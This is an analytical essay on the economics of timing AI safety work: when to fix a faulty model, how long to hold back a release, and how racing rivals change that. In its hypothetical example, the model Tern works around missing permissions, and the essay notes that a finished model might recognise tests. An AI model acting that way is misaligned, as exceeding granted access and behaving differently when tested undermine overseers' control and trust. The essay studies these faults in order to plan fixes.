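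### Which unknowns about an AI fault resolve by themselves

Much of the uncertainty for Tern's engineers is technical, including how many rounds of retraining the fix would take and whether Tern would then go back to giving up. If the fix could take anywhere from 1 to 1,000 researcher-months, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the standard deviation of the effort is about 1.6 times its average, which gives a β of about 1.2. Pindyck expected β to exceed 1 for many research projects.

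If the interest rate is zero and input costs are certain, Pindyck's critical cost is (1 + ½β²) times the benefit. The laboratory could then start even if it expected the full fix to cost 1.7 times what it was worth, because it could stop if the work went badly. The model applies only roughly here, because Pindyck's firm gets steady news about its progress, while Tern's engineers may learn from a failed month only that the fix is harder than they had hoped.

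Other unknowns, including the price of compute, the quality of automated research tools and government rules for AI agents, will resolve even if the laboratory does nothing. Even modest uncertainty of this kind can outweigh a lot of technical uncertainty. Pindyck considers a project worth 10, on which a firm can spend at most 2 a year, with interest at 5 percent. The project's critical cost is 8.9 with no uncertainty and 13.8 with technical uncertainty (β = 1). If input costs also fluctuate by 20 percent a year, the critical cost drops to 7.6, so the firm should be more reluctant to start than if it faced no uncertainty.

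The cost of AI research could easily fluctuate by more than that, and it may also fall over time, which is a reason to wait even when there is nothing to learn. Applying Pindyck's model mechanically would therefore often lead an AI developer to wait. But in his model a firm loses only time by waiting, because an unbuilt power plant harms nobody. A developer already selling a faulty AI model also has to count the harm it does in the meantime.

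A developer can also learn how difficult a fix is from other people's work. *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (Al-Aradi, Cartea and Jaimungal, 2018) models an investor who can pay to extract oil from a field of uncertain size. The investor's estimate of the reserve improves over time, before most of the money is spent, so waiting has value even though the uncertainty is technical. That value shrinks as the deadline for investing approaches. Tern's laboratory would be in a similar position if another developer had the same fault and was about to publish what it had tried.

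Suppose that in the 40-or-120 example, the developer can learn the fix's cost for free in a year, or learn it now by spending the first 10. Waiting is still worth 13.6 minus the year's harm. Spending the 10 now is worth 10 minus half the year's harm, because the fault remains only if the fix turns out to be too expensive. Starting now is therefore better if the year's harm is more than about 7.3. The free answer will also never arrive if every developer waits for another to publish it.

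### The argument for waiting for better tools

AI developers have a reason to wait that the utilities did not have. Their own products may soon be able to do much of the repair work. The argument for waiting has four premises: better tools will arrive soon, they will make this particular fix much cheaper, work done now will be of little use by then, and the fault will do little harm in the meantime.

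AI agents outdid human researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues, which is good evidence that the tools are improving. But it is hard to say when they will be good enough to fix a fault like Tern's. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will have transformative effects. According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in July, Ord also thinks that AI systems improving their own successors probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't rule it out. Repairing one fault may not require tools nearly that powerful, but a developer that waits for a tool with no known arrival date has no limit on how much harm it will accept.

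It is also uncertain how much the tools will help with a given fault. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Amodei's view is that current models make this research far more productive, which Gan sees as a reason for optimism but not as a number a regulator could rely on. Tern's fault is a hard case because it appears in long tasks that are slow to score. A research agent trained on the same practice tasks as Tern might also overreach while repairing Tern.

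Economic models of safety research are best suited to examining the premise that early work will be of little use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory over the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. The laboratory divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI model.

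Gan finds that if the extra compute for safety comes from customers, the laboratory should spend relatively more of it early, because early knowledge protects against more of the remaining danger. In one scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, while customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Gan takes the 75 percent as an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the result isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

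The advice to start early reverses if safety research becomes more productive fast enough. It also depends on Gan's assumption that the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount, determines the speed of learning. A 5 percent share amounts to twice as much compute after six months, yet in the baseline model it produces no more knowledge. More compute might well speed up the research, so this assumption leaves out part of the case for waiting. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan allows for later research to be more productive and for early knowledge to lose value as models change. Both favour a later start, but he weighs them against the danger of going unprotected until the work begins.

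The harm done while waiting for a cheaper fix can outweigh the saving. Suppose the laboratory sells Tern with the classifier, which leaves $300 million of expected harm in the first year, and a later retraining is certain to work. If new tools would cut the compute for retraining from $50 million to $10 million, waiting for them saves $40 million. The fault does about $25 million of expected harm a month, so waiting benefits society only if the tools arrive within about seven weeks. But the laboratory itself bears only $40 million of the year's harm, so it could wait up to a year before its own losses exceeded the saving.

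The fault may also get worse while the laboratory waits. Tern's successor is learning from the same practice tasks, and it could also pick up Tern's habits if Tern helps produce its training data. Customers may come to rely on Tern working around missing permissions, and a later fix would then break their systems. Each of these could increase both the cost of the fix and the harm. In the 40-or-120 example, if a year's delay adds 10 to both possible costs, the value of waiting falls from 13.6 to 9.1, before counting any harm.

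### Which safety work to do early

Even if better tools are on the way, a developer doesn't have to postpone everything. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord asked when different kinds of work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, would do the most good. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the more likely people working on it now are to choose the wrong problem or method, or to struggle with work that later tools would make easy.

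Other considerations favour early work. Changes of direction and improvements in skills or organisation help more when they come sooner, because there is more time to benefit from them. Early effort can also attract money and people for later work. Some research has many stages that have to happen in order, so adding staff at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure how much this last point mattered.

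Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable if done early. He assumed that human-level AI was about 25 to 35 years away. A fault that testers have already found in a finished model is a much closer target, so nearsightedness is much less of a reason to wait. Tern's laboratory knows which model has the problem and has 40 logs of it. The main reason for delay left in Ord's argument is the hope of better tools. His argument for making improvements early applies directly to better tests, which would help with every later attempt at a fix.

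Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives another reason to work early when the deadline is unknown. If the deadline is near, few people will have had time to work on the problem, and with logarithmic returns each extra unit of work then adds more to the chance of success. Suppose that Tern's successor will get access to hospital systems in either three months or twelve, and that 20 engineers will work on the fault until then. They will have put in 60 researcher-months if the deadline is in three months and 240 if it is in twelve. An extra researcher-month now adds about four times as much to the chance of success in the three-month case, so the laboratory should give that case equal weight even if it is only a quarter as likely.

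Cotton-Barratt used the same reasoning to compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. By the median estimates of researchers he asked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, but work aimed at it would be 1.5 times as relevant, and the total amount of such work would be only a tenth as large. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5, and by 10 for the smaller total, makes extra work on early arrival about three times as valuable.

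That calculation assumes that work today doesn't affect how much others do later. If work instead attracts more work at a steady rate, the result depends on how much people have already done, and work aimed at late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be between the two models. Each estimate came from only five to eight people, and he noted that using a different person's answers could reverse the conclusion. The reasoning about deadlines is more useful to a developer than these ratios.

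### Trying a fix on a small scale first

Instead of starting the full fix or waiting, a developer can try the fix on a small scale. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) analyses this kind of choice for firms deciding whether to adopt AI. A firm can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait a year to see how much AI improves. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and the paper's numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

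Full deployment earns money at once, but the firm can't recover the cost of installation, and the installed system gains only a fraction ρ of the following year's improvement in AI. A pilot costs a smaller amount *p* and earns nothing at first, but it makes the firm better at using AI. A year later, the firm decides whether to deploy fully. The pilot is better than waiting if *p* is less than the expected discounted value that the new skill adds to that decision.

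In one example, the firm expects AI to improve by 80 percent, and ρ is 0.2. A pilot is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If ρ is 0.8, the firm keeps most of the improvement, and deployment is the best option, worth 0.358. Faster expected progress can therefore make a firm less willing to commit today, because it also makes waiting and piloting more attractive.

Retraining a small copy of Tern is a pilot, and by the same test, its value depends on what stays useful when the laboratory moves on to the next model. Repaired practice tasks and new tests can help with Tern's successor, but changes to Tern's weights probably can't. Similarly, if most of the work on the full fix will carry over to later models, the laboratory has less reason to wait for better tools before committing to it.

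Tewari's model understates the value of a safety pilot in one respect, because it assumes that a firm knows in advance how much it will learn. Tewari lists this as a limitation. Tern's engineers don't know whether a fix exists, so a pilot might save them from paying for a full retraining that can't work. But a small copy may not behave like Tern, even though the fixes in Chen and colleagues' study carried over to larger models.

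"Commit late" is riskier advice for a developer with a known fault than for a firm adopting AI. A firm that abandons its pilot loses only the cost of the pilot, but a developer that abandons a fix still has a faulty model, which continues to do harm if customers are using it. Tewari briefly considers business lost to competitors during a delay, and subtracts it from the value of waiting and piloting. Harm from a fault can be subtracted in the same way. In the example with ρ at 0.2, the pilot is worth 0.215 more than full deployment, so the firm should commit at once if the delay would do more harm than that.

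Tewari also advises firms to decide which pilot results will lead to full deployment and which will end the pilot. For Tern, the laboratory might spend two weeks retraining the small copy, then start the full retraining if the copy's rate of overreach falls by at least half without an increase in abandoned tasks. If the copy doesn't meet both conditions, the laboratory still has to decide what to do about the customers using Tern.

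## How long to hold back a model while the fix proceeds

A developer that has started work on a fix still has to choose when to release the model. Each extra week of delay makes the model a little safer if the work goes well, but it also reduces the developer's sales and keeps a useful product from customers. The best length for the delay depends on how quickly the weekly safety gain shrinks relative to these weekly losses.

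### A formula for the length of a hold

Suppose that releasing a model today would cause a disaster with probability *p*₀, and that work on the fix lowers this risk at a rate of *k* per month, so that after *t* months it is *p*₀e^(−*kt*). Let *V* be the difference in value between a release that goes well and one that goes badly, and let each month of delay cost *d*. Counting the bad outcome as zero, a release after *t* months is worth

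*V*(1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*)) − *dt*.

The work removes expected harm at a rate of *kp*₀*V*e^(−*kt*) per month, which falls as the model gets safer. The hold should end when that rate has dropped to *d*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*kp*₀*V*/*d*) / *k*

months. If *kp*₀*V* is below *d* from the start, the formula gives a negative number and the best hold is zero.

The table uses *p*₀ = 0.2, *V* = 100 and *d* = 1.

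| *k* per month | Time for the risk to halve | Best hold | Risk at release | Gain over releasing today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 week | 1.4 months | 0.3% | 18.3 |
| 1 | 3 weeks | 3.0 months | 1% | 16.0 |
| 0.136 | 5 months | 7.4 months | 7.4% | 5.3 |
| 0.06 | 12 months | 3.0 months | 17% | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 14 months | None | 20% | 0 |

Very easy and very hard fixes both call for short holds. At *k* = 1, three months are enough to remove almost all the risk. At *k* = 0.06, the laboratory also stops after three months, because the work was barely worth the delay at the start and by then no longer is. Fixes of middling difficulty call for the longest holds, because progress is slow enough to take a while but fast enough to justify the delay. An outsider therefore can't tell from the length of a hold how hard the fault is to fix. With these numbers, a six-week hold, like the delay Amodei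 described, would suit either a fix that halves the risk every week or one that takes more than a year to halve it.

Whatever the rate of progress, the developer should hold the model back for no longer than *p*₀*V*/(*ed*), where *e* is about 2.72, which is 7.4 months in this example. The risk at release is *d*/(*kV*), which doesn't depend on *p*₀, so a model that starts out riskier should be held back longer but released at the same risk.

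For Tern with its classifier, the expected harm *p*₀*V* is $300 million, and a month off the market costs the laboratory about $130 million in profit. If that lost profit approximates society's loss, the laboratory should hold Tern back for at most about 26 days, however fast the fix proceeds, and only if the risk halves within about seven weeks. Without the classifier, the expected harm is $1.2 billion and the limit is 3.4 months, so a good stopgap shortens the hold. If the laboratory counts only the $40 million of harm that it would bear itself, it should release Tern with the classifier at once unless the risk halves in less than a week.

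The formula assumes that risk falls smoothly, as it might if engineers were repairing hundreds of practice tasks one by one. If the fix instead comes all at once and the laboratory can tell that it works, the laboratory should release the model that day. Until then, it should use the earlier stopping rule to decide when to give up. The formula also compares only release dates and leaves out the option of not releasing the model. If success is worth 100 and a disaster is worth −500, releasing a model with a 20 percent risk of disaster has an expected value of −20. If such a fault can't be fixed, the laboratory should shelve the model or sell it only where the fault can do little harm, rather than release it after a short hold.

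### Changing the plan as results come in

A laboratory rarely knows *k* when the hold begins but can estimate it from repeated tests. Suppose Tern overreaches in 40 of 2,000 tasks at the start and in 15 after a month of repairs. If the chance of a disaster falls in proportion to the rate of overreach, *k* is ln(40/15), or about 1. The counts are small, so the 95 percent range for *k* is about 0.4 to 1.6. With the values in the table, the best total hold could be from 2.2 to 5.3 months.

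Reviewing the hold helps only if the laboratory can learn something new. When *k* is known to be 1, the risk after one month is 7.4 percent, and the formula gives two more months, as planned. Suppose instead that *k* is equally likely to be 1 or 0, where 0 means that the work achieves nothing. A laboratory that has to set the release date in advance should hold for 2.3 months, for an expected gain of 6.7. If it can learn the value of *k* after one month, it should continue to three months if *k* is 1 and release at once if *k* is 0, for an expected gain of 7.5.

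A review can also justify starting a hold that would otherwise be a mistake. If the work has only a 5 percent chance of achieving anything, the best fixed hold is zero. But a two-week hold, extended to three months only if the risk is falling quickly, has a small positive value of about 0.3. This requires that the two weeks of tests be informative and that the laboratory be willing to end the hold if they go badly.

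How much a developer loses by waiting can also change during a hold. A rival's launch might make another month of delay much more damaging, or less damaging if the developer no longer has a lead to protect. Fudenberg and Koh model such a race directly in their work on pacing.

### Bostrom's case for a late and brief pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies the same kind of calculation to the launch of AI far more capable than people. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who are already alive, who have an average of about 40 years left. He assumes that a failed launch kills everyone, and that after a successful one, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

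If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

When the launch can wait, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, as in the hold formula. The cost of delay is that people go on dying of other causes. With *m*₀ as the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ as the rate after a success (1/1,400) and *r* as the rate at which the risk falls, the best wait in years is

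*t* = ln(*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)) / *r*.

The extra *m*₀ appears alongside *r* because anyone who dies while waiting can no longer be killed by the launch. The table lists some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
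| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The 20 percent column has the same shape as the hold example, with the longest wait at a middling rate of progress.

Bostrom then adds other considerations and says they leave the basic result intact. That fairly describes the middle rows. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the recommended wait goes from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people discount the future at 3 percent a year. It drops to 6.7 if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if people value each extra year of life less than the one before. But if progress is only 1 percent a year, the same changes move the recommended wait from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years. The model is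 therefore of little use for choosing a launch date when safety work is slow, which is also when the choice matters most.

Much of the paper's practical advice comes from a version of its model in which the rate of safety progress changes. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly and use it to help with the research. He assumes that the risk then falls at 70 percent a year for about 3.6 months, 25 percent for another year, 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, the best pause after completion is 9.4 months for an initial risk of 20 percent and 1.3 years for 50 percent. If developers could also skip the five-year run-up, then at 20 percent risk they should do so and pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's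 phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sums up this advice to build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it.

The exact pause lengths depend mostly on where Bostrom put the boundaries between phases. In 32 of the 44 cases where this version recommends a pause, the pause ends exactly when an assumed phase ends. The more useful lesson is to keep holding the model back while tests show rapid progress and to reconsider when progress slows.

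Bostrom's argument suggests that an AI developer should hold back a finished model rather than slow its development. The Tern example partly supports this, since the laboratory had no logs of overreach to read until it had trained Tern. But nobody has measured the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects, and it would be smaller if the finished model could recognise tests. Bostrom also counts the risk from AI only at launch, whereas a laboratory's staff may be using a dangerous model throughout the hold.

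Another version replaces the fixed launch date with a policy that depends on test results. The developer begins without knowing whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five levels in between, and runs a new test each time its work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at the time. Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one scenario, the average wait rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, the wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The benefit is small in every scenario, at most 3.6 percent of expected utility, partly because the tests are infrequent and crude. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

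He also warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance abruptly when it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent, because each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge have the same reasons to put it off again.

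Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive among the kinds he considers. It needs no new enforcement body, and it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But it can't last longer than the lead, which he puts at a few months.

### Future generations and the risk that remains

The most common objection in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it gives no weight to people not yet born. Bostrom's premise is that extinction is bad only because it kills everyone now alive. One commenter argues that this decides the answer in advance, because if only the living count and only AI can greatly extend their lives, a gamble on AI is bound to look attractive. Jan Kulveit objects that even the living want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end.

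Bostrom replies that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He agrees with Kulveit that concern for one's children favours waiting, but answers that concern for one's ageing parents favours hurrying. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counts future people, he argues that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

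This disagreement matters most when a fault improves slowly. Under the hold formula, if counting future generations makes *V* ten times as large, the best hold lengthens by up to ln 10/*k*, or 2.3/*k* months. In the first example, at *k* = 1, the hold goes from 3 months to 5.3. At *k* = 0.05, an immediate release becomes a hold of almost four years. People who disagree about future generations can therefore roughly agree on what to do about a fault that a few months of work can mostly fix, but not about one that hardly improves. Even someone who cares mainly about the distant future would not wait forever, because other disasters could happen first. In Binder's 2021 model, as Bostrom summarises it, the wait ends when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the rate of background risk.

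Another objection is that the risk at the recommended launch date is often very high. In the version with discounting, better lives and diminishing value of extra years, if the initial risk is 50 percent and progress is 10 percent a year, the recommended launch has a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone. If progress is 1 percent a year, the chance is 47.9 percent. Bostrom notes that the risk could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. His model therefore treats a one-in-five chance of extinction the same as the certain death of a fifth of the population, and few people would approve a launch that was certain to kill that many. Someone who gives any weight to future people should think the chance of extinction is worse, since it might leave nobody to have descendants.

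The model also omits outcomes worse than death. One commenter gives the example of a powerful few using obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Its reasons for lengthening or shortening a hold are safer to rely on than its dates.

### Who should give up compute for safety work

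Work on a fix needs chips that would otherwise serve customers or train the next model. Gan's model of compute allocation, cited above in favor of starting safety work early, also compares taking compute from each of these uses. In the model, a laboratory initially gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. A regulator caps the total loss of service to customers and lets no stage of AI progress be delayed by more than 12 months.

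Taking compute from capability research slows AI progress, while taking it from customers does not. Halving the research share would extend the 18-month period by only 4.1 months, because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives. In Gan's baseline, a unit of compute taken from research therefore reduces the danger by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

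But slower research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when the research is finished. Whether to take compute from research or from customers therefore depends on how many of those chips could then serve customers. If all of them could, customers would eventually get 95 percent of the compute, so a delay would deprive them of a lot of service. Taking compute from customers would then remove about a third more danger than taking it from research, for the same loss of service. If none of the chips could serve customers, taking compute from research would have an advantage of about the same size. Taking compute from customers is the better choice only if their eventual share would be above 63.5 percent.

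Which choice is cheaper also depends on how much of its compute the laboratory already spends on research. Once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, slowing it is cheaper, however many chips customers could use later. Gan reports from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That points towards slowing research, but the figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could still be below 64 percent.

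In Gan's main scenario, how the laboratory spreads the extra safety work over time matters more than whether the compute comes from customers or research. If customers give up a constant share of compute, so that 14.8 percent goes to safety throughout, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. For the same total loss of service, the laboratory could spend 25.8 percent on safety until AI is three-tenths of the way to the final level of capability, and 5 percent after that, which would lower the probability to 52.1 percent. A more finely adjusted schedule lowers it to 51 percent. Taking some of the compute from research improves the constant plan by less than 3 percentage points, even if customers could use none of the freed chips. Early safety work protects against more of the later danger. It also takes less from customers, because the laboratory has fewer chips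 and weaker models at that stage, so the service they give up is worth less.

Gan assumes many of the inputs besides the starting risk, so these numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. If the starting probability is 25 percent instead, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent, and the choice between customers and research stays the same.

Gan also asks how much a regulator loses by fixing the compute shares before it knows how well safety research works. He tries 13 possible versions of the safety technology. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the best plan chosen in advance gives a probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than a plan chosen with full knowledge. The comparison covers only plans with constant shares, so it doesn't measure what the regulator could gain by changing the shares along the way.

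In the hold example, the best decision depended heavily on *k*. Gan's result differs because the regulator has already decided how much service customers may lose. It uses that whole allowance whether or not safety research is productive, and the best way to use it hardly changes. A laboratory choosing the length of a hold is still deciding how much to give up, so it has more reason to find out how quickly the work reduces the risk.

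Committing early does much more harm if safety work also advances capability. The fixed plan can then leave the risk up to 5.9 points higher than an informed plan would, if all the freed chips can serve customers. With this spillover, AI progress slips less and customers lose less service, so the regulator could have required more safety work than it planned. In Gan's exercise, knowing in advance whether there is a spillover would eliminate this extra risk, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. For Tern, training the model to respect permissions might also make it better at following complicated instructions. The laboratory should check for such gains early, because they would make up for part of the delay.

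## How rivals change the timing

So far, each month of a hold has cost the developer a fixed amount. If a rival could release first during that month, the developer may also lose a position that it can't get back. Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would to keep a rival from acting first.

The risk of coming second reduces the option value of waiting. In Pindyck's example, building the factory today was worth $300, and waiting a year for the price to settle was worth $386. Suppose the market has room for only one factory and a rival may build it during the year. If the rival does so with probability *h*, waiting is worth (1 − *h*) × $386, which is less than $300 once *h* exceeds 22 percent. The firm would still learn the price, but it might no longer be able to use that information.

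Even a modest reward for being first can make a developer release much earlier. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) considers two developers whose models get better and safer at a slowing rate. Suppose that each year closes 63 percent of the remaining gap to the best possible quality, and that the developers discount at 10 percent a year. A developer without rivals would release after 29 months. If the first to release gets 60 percent of the market, releasing first becomes as good as releasing second after about 9 months, so one of them releases then.

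By that point the model has reached 51 percent of its possible quality, compared with 91 percent after 29 months. Qi's example assumes that harm grows with the square of the shortfall in quality, so the early model is 29 times as harmful as the later one. The paper is preliminary, and it probably exaggerates the rush because it assumes that market shares depend only on who was first, regardless of quality.

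### Why the size of a shared catastrophe can drop out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) compares leading with following when the prize is much larger. In its model, two developers race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S* and the winner the rest. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe and each developer loses *D*, including the one that did not deploy.

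Deploying first is therefore worth

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and coming second is worth

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A developer that expects its rival to deploy will go first as soon as leading is worth more than following. Both amounts include the expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels out, and the developer deploys when

*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

If *I* = 10, *S* = 0.1 and π = 0.5, the developer deploys once the prize is worth more than 25, whether a catastrophe would cost 100 or 100 million.

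Deploying at that point can still mean an expected loss, because going first has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which is 133 if *D* is 100 and 1,133 if *D* is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the lower threshold of 25 and this one the suicide region. If the prize is worth 60 and *D* is 100, going first has an expected value of −33 and coming second −47, so the developer deploys even though it expects to lose. A larger catastrophe widens the range because it raises only the upper threshold. With *D* at 100, a planner acting for both developers would wait until the prize was worth 220, since a catastrophe would hit both of them.

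### If the rival might wait, or the fix might work

With a prize of 60, both developers would be better off if neither deployed, because each would then get zero. Tan sets this outcome aside because the race has already begun and each side assumes the other will accelerate. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a different result for players who have not yet chosen whether to race. In their model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

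The cancellation is exact only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose that if the developer waits, the rival deploys with probability *h*, and otherwise nobody does. The developer should then deploy only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *h*)(1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S* − *hS*)π).

The table gives this threshold for the same values of *I*, *S* and π.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if a catastrophe costs 100 | Threshold if it costs 1,000 |
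|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 37 | 148 |
| 50% | 82 | 612 |
| 0% | 133 | 1,133 |

Even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. For the very large catastrophes that concern Tan, this chance affects the decision more than the cost of deployment does.

The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys. Tan considers a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. With *S* at zero, a developer that puts its own chance of safety at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4 should deploy for a prize of 10 if *D* is 50, and for any prize if *D* is 100. If it put both chances at 0.5, the threshold would be 20. So the developers most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry, as long as each believes its own system is safer. Amodei's case for keeping a careful company at the front of the field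 has the same structure, and the same weakness if several companies each believe they are the careful one.

A developer with a known fault can also fix it before deploying. Suppose the work would raise its π from 0.5 to 0.8, the prize is worth 60, and *D* is 100. Deploying the fixed system is then worth +13, deploying the faulty one today is worth −33, and coming second to a rival with the same fault is worth −47. Ignoring the cost of the work, the developer should fix the system first unless the chance of being overtaken is above 77 percent. The size of the catastrophe does not cancel out here, and a larger one strengthens the case for fixing first. The limit would be 54 percent if there were no catastrophe to fear, and 96 percent if *D* were 1,000.

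Tan therefore addresses a narrower question than the developer's, comparing leading with following at a single moment and at equal risk. Tan leaves valuing the option to wait to later research, and also assumes a fixed safety learning rate. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) relaxes that assumption by letting developers pay voluntarily into a fund that speeds up safety research.

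If both developers had the fix, the deployment threshold would fall from 25 to about 16, because a safer system is worth more. The prize needed for deployment to have a positive expected value would fall much further, from 133 to 42. Better safety can therefore lead developers to deploy earlier while making deployment less of a mistake.

The cancellation hardly applies to an ordinary product like Tern. If the laboratory came second, it would lose some weeks of sales, far less than the whole market, and Tan's threshold rises without limit as *S* approaches one-half. An incident caused by the rival's model would also harm the laboratory much less than one caused by its own.

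### Two firms that can slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would voluntarily hold back. In their model, two firms see each other's progress and choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety, which includes alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate *g* between zero and one.

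A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety. It can then happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as the gap widens. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

Racing means both firms always develop at full speed. When firms are pacing, they both advance at speed *g* if they are level with each other and with safety. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader may go some distance beyond safety before pausing to let safety or its rival catch up.

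If the firms start level with safety and discount the future at rate *r*, the two plans are worth the following per unit of current profit:

pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)),

racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising risk. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

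The left side is the danger that racing adds, and the right side is the extra profit growth that it brings.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = ½ and λ = 0.9. The cutoff is 0.5, so both firms prefer pacing, which is worth 0.40, compared with 0.345 for racing. But they may still race, because if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gets only 0.340. Pacing and racing are both equilibria, meaning neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

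High risk can rule out racing because it makes slowing down worthwhile even for a firm acting alone. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's, for a net loss of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 in the example. If λ exceeds this loss, a leader gains by staying level with safety for a while, even if its rival never slows down. Universal racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Even under pacing, the leader races forever if safety starts far behind, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up.

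The example also shows how much risk selfish firms might tolerate. If time is measured in years, the cutoff of 0.5 means that pacing is the better plan only if racing carries at least a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year. If safety advances at *g* = 0.9, the figure drops to about 10 percent. These values are illustrative, but Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that faster safety progress and greater patience both favour pacing. They count only lost profits, and note that firms that cared about wider losses would pace more readily.

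### Which assumptions produce the opposite conclusions

In Tan's model, the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, enough danger can stop it. The main reason for the difference is how a rival responds when a developer waits. Tan's rival deploys anyway, at the same risk, and takes nearly everything. Fudenberg and Koh's rival sees the restraint and can match it, and a firm that falls behind keeps earning and can catch up. In their model, a leader that slows down also reduces the danger.

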